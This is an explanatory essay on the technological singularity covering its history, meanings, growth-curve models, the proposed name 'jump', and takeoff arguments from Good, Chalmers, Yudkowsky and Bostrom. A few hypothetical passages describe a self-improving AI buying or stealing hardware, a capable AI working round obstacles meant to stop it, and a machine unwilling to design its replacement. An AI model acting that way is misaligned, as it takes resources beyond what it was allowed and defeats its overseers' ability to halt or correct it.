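# The technological singularity as a jump in machine intelligence, and whether it can be dated to a year such as 2178

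## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is a supposed future transition in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to predict. In most versions, the intelligence is artificial. Researchers build a machine that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work, including designing machines, and its successors arrive too quickly for people to follow. The idea is nearly seventy years old and has acquired many meanings, so two people who disagree about whether "the singularity" is coming may have different events in mind.

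### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the subject through a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled that they had talked about how technology kept speeding up. Progress seemed, he wrote, to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence, which Anders Sandberg quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date.

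The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

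Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined Good's explosion with Ulam's word, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The magazine piece likened the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. All four depend on better computer hardware, though the biological route does so only indirectly. The essay's abstract predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised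 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 is still ahead.

Vinge expected the change to be fast because he saw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries things out in the real world, one generation at a time, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what-ifs" in their heads. Vinge thought machines that ran the what-ifs even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. *Technological Singularity*, a version of the same essay, calls the event a singularity because people will have to discard their old models at that point, and "a new reality rules".

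The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolates long historical trends and dates the Singularity to 2045. He defended the word by comparing the difficulty of seeing past the Singularity to that of seeing past a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from behind which light cannot escape. People often leave out his qualification that, on current thinking, the faint radiation black holes emit reflects, in coded form, what is going on inside, so seeing past the boundary may be difficult but not impossible.

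The word's meaning has since changed. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, reports that writers have used it inconsistently and that the AI alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer uses it much. Company heads still use it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". He described the change as one exponential curve without a single decisive tipping point, whereas Ulam and Vinge had both spoken of a point.

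### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the meaning of "singularity" into three claims and named each one. Sandberg later found much the same three groupings across the literature. *Verticality* is the claim that at some point technology starts to develop so fast that a graph of progress looks vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that somebody creates an intellect far better than the best human ones. Bostrom (1997) had already defined such an intellect as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, and had left open whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. *Unpredictability* is the claim that past a certain date nobody can foresee anything much, apart perhaps from what the laws of physics determine.

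Vinge seemed to believe that superintelligence would arrive, that progress would become extremely rapid, and that the future would be unforeseeable, but he had not made clear whether all three claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true but the future was still fairly foreseeable, we should say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had described it wrongly. He granted that this question is purely verbal. The distinction still matters because each claim can be true while the other two are false, as in some of the models in Sandberg's survey.

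The economist Michael Kremer built a model in which growth accelerates without superintelligence. More people means more inventors, all with ordinary human brains, and their inventions let the land feed more people. The growth rate of population therefore rises with population, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

Superintelligence can also be modelled without any acceleration. If human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows along a straight line, *a* + *bt*, the line eventually crosses the human level and continues at the same rate. Sandberg calls this a "linear takeover". Drawing on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he adds that people are poor at telling apart degrees of intelligence well below their own, so the machines may seem stuck for years and then seem to leap through the human range, though their pace never changed. A report that AI "suddenly got good"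 is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the underlying curve.

Unpredictability can arise without either of the other two. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher in which price and quantity adjust to each other in successive rounds. With some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic. A tiny error in what we know about today's market then grows exponentially, making forecasts worthless beyond a certain number of rounds. This market has a prediction horizon even though it involves no intelligence greater than a human trader's.

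Of the three claims, unpredictability has the weakest case. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* gives the usual argument for it: if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. But this only shows that you could not always predict it, and LessWrong concedes that the argument does not rule out all predictions. Hal Finney made the point with insects, in one of the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) wrote for a discussion of Vinge's idea on the Extropians email list. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, including people, and this crude model of us is useful because some people do try to catch butterflies. Bostrom thought that we could predict much more than a butterfly can. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed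 of light, expected competing agents to obey the logic of economics, and thought that the values its builders gave it would largely determine what the world became. He also saw a practical problem with the unpredictability claim, because if nothing we do now has foreseeable effects after the singularity, we have no reason to try to influence the outcome. In an earlier message to an email list, Bostrom had suggested calling unpredictability "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the immensely accelerated change.

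A more modest version survives these objections. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* holds that we can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will want.

In a reply that the economist Robin Hanson quoted to the list, Vinge himself conceded that verticality was just "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. In another message he reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson complained that "singularity" then means little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that the definition leaves out Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, which Vinge would not defend. Hardly anyone would dispute the predicted transformation if it had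 no timing attached. As Hanson put it, most thoughtful people will grant that our descendants, given a billion years, might turn into something we cannot imagine, but Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades and a transformation of that size within a few years of it.

### Nine meanings in use

Sandberg lists nine meanings in all and ties most of them to particular writers. *Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's sense, means that technology grows exponentially or faster and society changes with it. *Self-improving technology* means that better tools let people make the next tools sooner. Good's *intelligence explosion* is the narrower case in which intelligence improves itself. The *emergence of superintelligence* means only that a smarter-than-human mind arrives, at whatever speed. The *prediction horizon* is Vinge's sense, the point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

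The remaining four are less familiar. A *phase transition* is a shift to a new form of organisation, like single cells joining to form bodies. A *complexity disaster* happens when a society benefits more and more from being interconnected but also becomes less and less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. An *inflexion point* is the moment when growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow. *Infinite progress* is the literal reading, in which the rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

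Some of these meanings are compatible. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. This combines the intelligence explosion with the emergence of superintelligence, and does not require infinity or unpredictability. Other meanings conflict. Someone who means accelerating change expects things to keep getting faster, whereas someone who means the inflexion point expects the acceleration to stop at the singularity. Sandberg adds that people may also misunderstand each other about whether the event is local (one system or small group takes off) or global (the whole economy does), and about whether "fast" refers to the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

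### Four shapes of growth

Let X be some measure of capability or output at time t, and let X′ be its rate of increase.

In **exponential** growth, the rate is proportional to the level already reached. This is written X′ = rX, which gives X = X₀e^(rt), where X₀ is the starting level and r is a constant. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. Over any s years, X grows by the factor e^(rs), so any stretch of the curve looks like any other of the same length once we rescale the vertical axis. The "knee" that people often point to, where the curve seems to turn upward, moves when the graph is redrawn with a taller axis.

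**Hyperbolic** growth has a stronger feedback, because the percentage growth rate rises with the level. An example is X′ = kX², which has the solution X = C/(T − t), where C = 1/k. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, and X becomes infinite at the date T.

A small difference in the growth rule separates those two shapes. Sandberg gives the general rule X′ = gX^φ, under which growth is exponential if φ equals 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is even slightly above 1. He also reports two cases from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, the result is a double exponential, e^(e^t − 1), which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the result is e^(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite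 date can therefore depend on a detail that would be hard to determine from noisy historical records.

A hyperbolic model can be useful even to people who don't believe in the infinity it predicts. Sandberg compares its singularity to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. The date T is best read in the same way, as a time by which the model must already have broken down and some other process, which the formula cannot predict, will have taken over.

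**Logistic** growth follows X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is a ceiling. The solution is X = K/(1 + e^(−rK(t − M))). Growth looks exponential while X is far below K. It is fastest at the midpoint M, when X is K/2, and then slows as X approaches K. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery makes the next one harder.

A **step** stays at a finite level L until some date D, then jumps to a higher finite level H and stays there. A real system would need some time to get from L to H, so its step would be a very steep ramp, which could be drawn as a logistic curve compressed into a short enough period.

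The table illustrates the four shapes with invented numbers. The exponential doubles every ten years. The hyperbola is 30/(30 − t), the logistic has a ceiling of 64 and its midpoint in year 30, and the step goes from 1 to 64 in year 30.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 12.8 | 1 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 6 | 21.3 | 1 |
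| 29 | 7.5 | 30 | 29.8 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 40 | 16 | no meaning | 51.2 | 64 |
| 60 | 64 | no meaning | 63.0 | 64 |

The exponential has no break in year 30 or any other year, so we can date a singularity on it only by choosing a threshold. If 64 stands for "human level", for example, the curve reaches it in year 60, but a threshold of 128 would delay the date by a decade. The date depends on the threshold as much as on the curve. This is a problem for the claim that we are inside a singularity that is also a smooth exponential, because nothing about the curve makes any year a better choice than the year before it.

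The hyperbola does have a date built into its formula, year 30, when it goes to infinity. After that the formula gives negative numbers (−3 in year 40), which suggests it no longer describes anything. The logistic has a midpoint in year 30, which is a real feature of the curve, but someone living through that year would notice only that change had been fast for a while. In year 29 the hyperbola is at 30 and the logistic at 29.8, so a single measurement would not show whether the process was about to go to infinity or level off. The step is the only one of the four curves with both a date and a height, but its measurements for the first 29 years are all 1 and give no warning of either.

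Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the dictionary senses of "singularity", and two of them apply to these curves. In one, a quantity becomes infinite, which is true only of the hyperbola. In the other, looser sense, a function has no derivative at some point, meaning the curve has no definite slope there. The step, a sudden rise between two finite levels, also qualifies in this sense because it has a break at the date D. The exponential and the logistic are smooth everywhere, so they have no singularity in either sense. That is true even of Kurzweil's exponentials, which did much to popularize the word. This is one reason some people prefer a different name.

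### How sudden, and when

People who accept that greater-than-human intelligence is possible disagree about whether the transition would be abrupt and whether anyone can know its year. In a 1998 message, Vinge sorted the outcomes by abruptness into no singularity (or none that anyone would recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is hard if short and soft if long. Vinge called betting on such things "really foolish" but ranked the outcomes anyway. He thought a very hard takeoff, starting from networks of many small devices, was the most likely. Next came no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Tied for third were computer-aided human intelligence and a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into a kind of superorganism. He recalled an audience member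 at a 1982 conference saying that this merging had happened centuries ago.

A sudden singularity would be hard to date in advance. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge suggested that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of a random, innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that the company perhaps did not intend, or as the chaotic climax of an arms race. If it can start with an innocent experiment, there may be no earlier trend from which to predict the year. Smooth growth provides a trend to extrapolate, but an exponential curve has no special year until somebody chooses a threshold. A hyperbola will appeal to anyone who wants an event that is both sudden and predictable to the year, because its formula supplies a date, but hardly anybody believes that the formula holds all the way to that date.

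## The proposal to call it a jump

Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that leading AI builders think the singularity has arrived, and described it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Machines could do that slowly, without anything becoming infinite or unknowable. Andreas Dengel, of the German research centre DFKI, objected in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* that Altman's talk of being "in the singularity" gives a deceptive picture. People were complaining about the word long before this, including many who take superintelligence seriously.

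### What is wrong with "singularity"

The most common complaint about the term "singularity" is that it suggests infinity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many of its proponents expect only exponential growth. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, a mathematically trained writer disliked the term for the same reason. The writer pointed out that a simple exponential could describe the explosion even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235.

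The computer scientist Ed Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that this second claim is mistaken, because human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems to be right about the history, but he agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. He asked whether there is room to reach 10% or even 100% a year, and thought most people would count a large enough increase as a singularity, though growth would remain finite.

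Andreas Ehn argued for the literal reading in a comment on *Better word than "singularity"*, a 2008 blog post. He supposed that machines as intelligent as people would need two years to double the speed of computers. They would then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computing power became infinite four years after the start. Ehn admitted that this ignores any physical limits to computation, which he called "a big assumption".

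The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had already explained what happens when the assumption fails. In 1998, he commented on Vinge's idea in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, writing that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular. For example, if we subtract cX³ from the hyperbolic growth rate kX², X levels off at k/c instead of going to infinity, however small c is. Vinge replied that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything became infinite.

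Vinge used the word in its sense from general relativity, "a place where a smooth simple model fails". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) defends the term by arguing that an IQ score would stop being meaningful for a mind orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, just as quantities such as density stop being meaningful at the centre of a black hole. This is a reasonable metaphor, but it describes a limit of our measuring instruments. The intelligence itself could still be finite, just as a horse has a finite weight even though a bathroom scale can't measure it. Tim Tyler also noticed, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, that people who defend the word with black holes can't decide whether they mean the event horizon or the singularity inside it.

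A separate objection is that the change may be gradual. Brad Templeton, who published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext form, argued this in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* in 2004, using language as his example. Our ancestors before language could not have understood poetry however long anyone spent explaining it, so the arrival of language was a singularity in Vinge's sense, but nobody can say exactly when language capable of Shakespeare arose. Templeton concluded that the term is wrong for people who know its mathematical meaning and meaningless to everyone else.

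Tyler doubted that there would be a sharp crossing point even for intelligence. People's scores on intelligence tests vary widely, so machines will overtake some people before others. Machines are also far ahead of us in some skills and far behind in others, which makes the crossing point even less sharp. He predicted that nobody would ever say that the singularity happened on a particular date.

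Brian Atkins, one of Templeton's readers, thought that if a machine improved itself fast enough, people could look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He was right that Templeton had assumed a slow transition. Other writers include an abrupt change in their definition of the singularity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* lists discontinuity, acceleration and superintelligence as the three things that all careful accounts of the singularity share, and Transpolitica defines the event as a "radical discontinuity in the history of humanity". People who use these definitions should have no objection to calling it a jump.

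The third complaint is about how the word affects its audience. Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, liked the way the idea jolted people out of expecting the future to continue in a straight line. He wanted them to expect an S-shaped curve instead, but he thought the mathematical overtones of "singularity" encouraged people with "apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a square wave, in which everything changes at once. The philosopher Max More also saw in the idea "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his own term. He liked "the transcendence", but noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations, so it isn't obviously less prone to apocalyptic readings. McCluskey is not among the eight commentators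 listed when Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the discussion under its original title.

One reply is that a name doesn't need to be accurate. A reader called Steve told Templeton in 2006 that people only need a pronounceable label that nobody has taken, and that they can learn what it means. He said that, as an Esperantist, he knew how hard it is to change the words people use.

### The arguments for and against "jump"

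We searched the web in English, German and Russian, as well as Wikipedia and a large archive of scientific preprints, and found no text that proposes "jump" as a replacement for "singularity" and none that pairs the word with the year 2178. Such a text may exist offline or in another language, but for now the proposal has no known author and no recorded reasons. We can still judge the word on its merits.

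The main merit of calling it a jump is that a jump has a bottom and a top. Brian Hurt, another of Templeton's readers, doubted that technology could grow to infinity, because the speed of light and the maximum density of stored information both limit it. If he is right, even explosive growth has to end at some finite level, and over a long enough period it may look like a rise from one plateau to another. For example, a hyperbola can start at 1 and become infinite in year 30. If a resistive term of Benford's kind caps it at 64, it takes about 27 years to climb from 1 to 8 and less than six more to reach 60. A historian who thinks in centuries would call that a jump, although the curve is smooth everywhere.

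"Jump" is also plain English, so Templeton's complaint about mathematical jargon doesn't apply to it. The word doesn't imply that what follows is unknowable, an implication that did some harm to the term "singularity". In 1998 Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse what would come after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Predicting a jump invites people to ask what will rise, how far, and over how long.

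The word "jump" implies that the transition will be abrupt, which is one of the main things people disagree about and needs its own argument. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers, for instance, the idea that AI might leap forward because adding hardware brings outsized gains. But if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would probably be using huge amounts of it long before they reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). A leap would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly. Calling the transition a jump also encourages the square-wave expectation that McCluskey wanted to get rid of.

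The word "jump" also leaves out the mechanism. In Good's account, machines improve machines, and this feedback is the only reason to expect anything dramatic. A jump could have any cause, including one lucky discovery that leads to no others. Like "the singularity", "the jump" has the fault of sounding like a single event. Templeton thought there had already been several singularities and might be more to come. Tyler listed the origin of life and the invention of photosynthesis as landmarks of the same general sort. He thought that saying a singularity will occur in some year because unique technological events will happen then is about as silly as dating a "sociological singularity" to the 1960s.

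It is also unclear where the jump starts. Ben Garfinkel coined the term "sudden emergence" for a path on which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a sudden jump to extremely capable ones. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki article on his term, contrasts this with an "explosive aftermath", in which the dramatic part comes after AGI. Either could happen without the other. AGI could arrive gradually and then set off explosive change, or arrive overnight and change the world at a moderate pace. Anyone who predicts a jump in 2178 would have to say which they mean, because the date could be right for one and decades off for the other.

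"Jump" is therefore a good name for one hypothesis about how machines will surpass us, but not for the whole subject, because people who expect gradual change couldn't use it without contradicting themselves.

### The rival names

Other people have suggested different replacements for "singularity". The table lists the assumptions each name implies when taken literally, which sometimes differ from what its inventor believed.

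| Name | Is the change abrupt? | Is the end level finite? | Does the name include a cause? | Is the far side beyond understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spike | Very steep | Yes, with a fall afterwards | No | No |
| Surge | No, only faster | Yes | No | No |
| Concept horizon | No | Left open | No | Yes, for a given observer |
| Transcension | Left open | Left open | No | Usually |
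| Intelligence explosion | Gradual start, then fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takeoff | Left open | Left open | No | No |

The writer Damien Broderick titled a 1997 book "The Spike" because the curve of technological progress looks like a spike on a graph. He suggested the term again to Templeton in 2004, after considering "the Curtain" and "the Wall" and finding that neither conveys acceleration. Templeton rejected "spike" as plain wrong because a spike comes back down, which would happen only in dystopian visions of the future. Broderick meant the term to convey a curve that steepens late and a barrier to confident prediction, not a later fall.

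More's "surge" is the most cautious of the names. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that progress would speed up impressively but people, institutions and economies would keep the curve well short of vertical. He accepted that superintelligence might arrive in a jump, but thought its effects on the world would be continuous.

Alexander Chislenko, who also commented in 1998, preferred "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer. Different people reach the limit of what they can understand at different times, and the limit moves as they do. He said most people had already reached it. The name fits Templeton's observation about gradual change better than any other discussed here, but it makes a date meaningless unless we also say whose horizon it is. Bostrom's earlier suggestion of "the horizon" for the unpredictability claim has the same drawback.

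"Transcension" emphasizes what people become. Sandberg used it for the version of the singularity in which we become something completely different and unknowable. He considered this version the most dangerous because it tends to end all further inquiry, much as saying "It is the Will of God" does. McCluskey's suggested replacement is therefore also Sandberg's name for the reading McCluskey was trying to discourage.

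Tyler wanted to go back to Good's "intelligence explosion". It is the only name in the table that includes a cause, at least in the sense that an explosion feeds on itself. Tyler answered the objection that explosions are sudden by saying that a real explosion starts gradually, grows exponentially and eventually peters out. But the name implies that growth in intelligence feeds on itself, so somebody who expects machines to pass us at a steady pace can't use it.

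In the 2008 post, Templeton himself chose "the takeoff", a familiar word that nobody will take literally. He worried that it might be too mild, and briefly considered "the Upheave" but decided it suggested vomiting. The advantage of a mild word is that people who disagree about how abrupt the change will be can all use it, and they already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. People who call it a "jump" more or less mean a hard takeoff.

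## The case for an abrupt jump

People who expect a hard takeoff have to explain why machine intelligence would rise quickly once it reached the human level. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Most people now give Good's reason, which is that a machine good enough at AI research would speed up that research.

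### From Good to Chalmers

Good (1962) gave an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms existed for only about the last million of them. Good inferred that engineers who had built the lizard-level machine could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and that a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage he expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it.

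This argument contains two reasons for a jump. One is that the range of human intelligence is narrow. If a genius is only slightly harder to build than an ordinary person, machines will quickly pass from ordinary intelligence to genius even if they never improve themselves. The other is the feedback from machines designing machines, which Good made famous in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good recognised that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. He also accepted that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business, but he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no such limit.

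Vinge relied on the same feedback. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he argued that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with natural selection and concluded that developments people had expected in a million years might happen within the next century. The comparison works best for problems that a mind can solve by thinking, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical steps such as chemical reactions.

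Chalmers turned the argument into premises that a critic can deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
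3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++ before too long. Each step is conditional on there being no "defeater", such as a disaster, a loss of interest, or people deliberately stopping the work.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise holds if people build the first AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably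 is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks at least as plausible now as in 2010.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers offers as one possible threshold for superintelligence. He also gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

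Even if all three premises are true, the rise might not be abrupt, because Chalmers defines "soon after" as within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. To get a faster rise, he adds the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than ours. This leads to the "speed explosion", which he traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and which has the same arithmetic as Ehn's four-year series. Chalmers accepts that physical law rules out the infinity at the end of the series, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence could go far beyond ours before reaching them.

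He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. It needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. Programming ability might explode and scientific reasoning improve with it, while wisdom hardly changed.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Proportionality is a claim about how much intelligence we gain by using intelligence to create more of it. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and describes three possibilities in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

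In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds don't change it to three decimal places. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs join a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and gradually raise its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system with sustainable returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals much more hardware, so it can improve without waiting for a new chip factory. When the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery, have laboratories make the first parts, and use the machinery to build faster processors.

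Yudkowsky's best argument for an intelligence explosion is that human history lacks the most important kind of reinvestment. Agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but nobody could use them to build a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than ours. This is a good reason not to predict the future of AI directly from the history of economic growth, but it doesn't establish how much steeper the curve would be.

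Bostrom wrote the same question as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort spent on improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort produces little progress. While people do the work, optimisation power depends on the number of researchers and computers. Once the system does most of the work, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence.

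We can put both halves of the fraction into Sandberg's general growth rule, with intelligence as the quantity that grows:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is intelligence (1 is the human level), c sets the initial growth rate, and p measures the strength of the feedback. Suppose that optimisation power is proportional to I. Then p is 0.5 if recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, 1 if it stays constant, and 2 if it falls in proportion to 1/I, so that a more intelligent system is also easier to improve. The solutions that start from I = 1 are (1 + ct/2)² for p = 0.5, e^(ct) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − ct) for p = 2. The table uses c = 0.1 a year, so every system initially grows at 10% a year.

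| p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 2.87 | in year 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 4 | in year 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite | in year 10 |

The dispute about abruptness is largely about the value of p. If p is above 1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(c(p − 1)) years, which can still be a long time. With p = 1.1, the system has not even tripled after ten years and takes a century to reach infinity, so the case for a jump requires p to be well above 1. Early data would do little to establish that, because after five years the weakest feedback in the table gives 1.56 and the strongest gives 2.

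Physical limits would turn the infinity into a finite jump. Suppose that p is 2 and that growth follows the formula until it reaches a limit of 1,000 times the human level. The system then takes nine years to get from 1 to 10 and a little less than one more year to get from 10 to 1,000, where it stays. A limit of a million would take only a few days longer to reach.

The rate c matters too. With p = 1 and c = 10 a year, intelligence grows about 22,000-fold in a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but anybody living through it would call it a jump. Whether growth looks like a jump also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The 22,000-fold growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people who agree on all the facts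 could still disagree about whether intelligence had exploded.

### Chain reactions and human evolution

Yudkowsky introduces his three possibilities with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase. Each doubling took minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the further decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

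A gradual increase in an input can produce a sudden change in the output, as Fermi's reactor experiment showed. His team added uranium layer by layer and pulled out the control rod a few inches at a time. At each stage the neutron level rose and then settled, until the last pull, when it kept rising. Someone who had only extrapolated the graph would have expected it to level off again, but Fermi knew it wouldn't because he understood how the atoms behaved.

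Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, which is wise because the comparison has several weaknesses. As long as there is plenty of uranium, the millionth fission is as easy as the first, but the next discovery may be harder than the last. The growth in a bomb is exponential, with p = 1 and an enormous c, so it doesn't support the idea that p is above 1 for intelligence. Nobody has an equivalent of Fermi's calculation for AI because, as Yudkowsky says, we don't have a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. The analogy may also make AI seem easier to stop than it would be, since a pile of uranium doesn't push the control rod back out, but a capable AI might look for ways round an obstacle.

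Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to improve. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concludes that big gains in mental performance did not require exponentially more selection. He calls this one-line version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a slightly fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

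The evolutionary evidence is indirect, because evolution selects for reproductive success and intelligence is only one contributor to it. Yudkowsky reads the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain became more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because its wiring improved, and not as direct evidence of how much intelligence a bigger brain gives. A more serious problem is that no hominid ever designed its descendants' brains. The fossil record may provide some evidence about recalcitrance, but it contains no example of intelligence improving intelligence.

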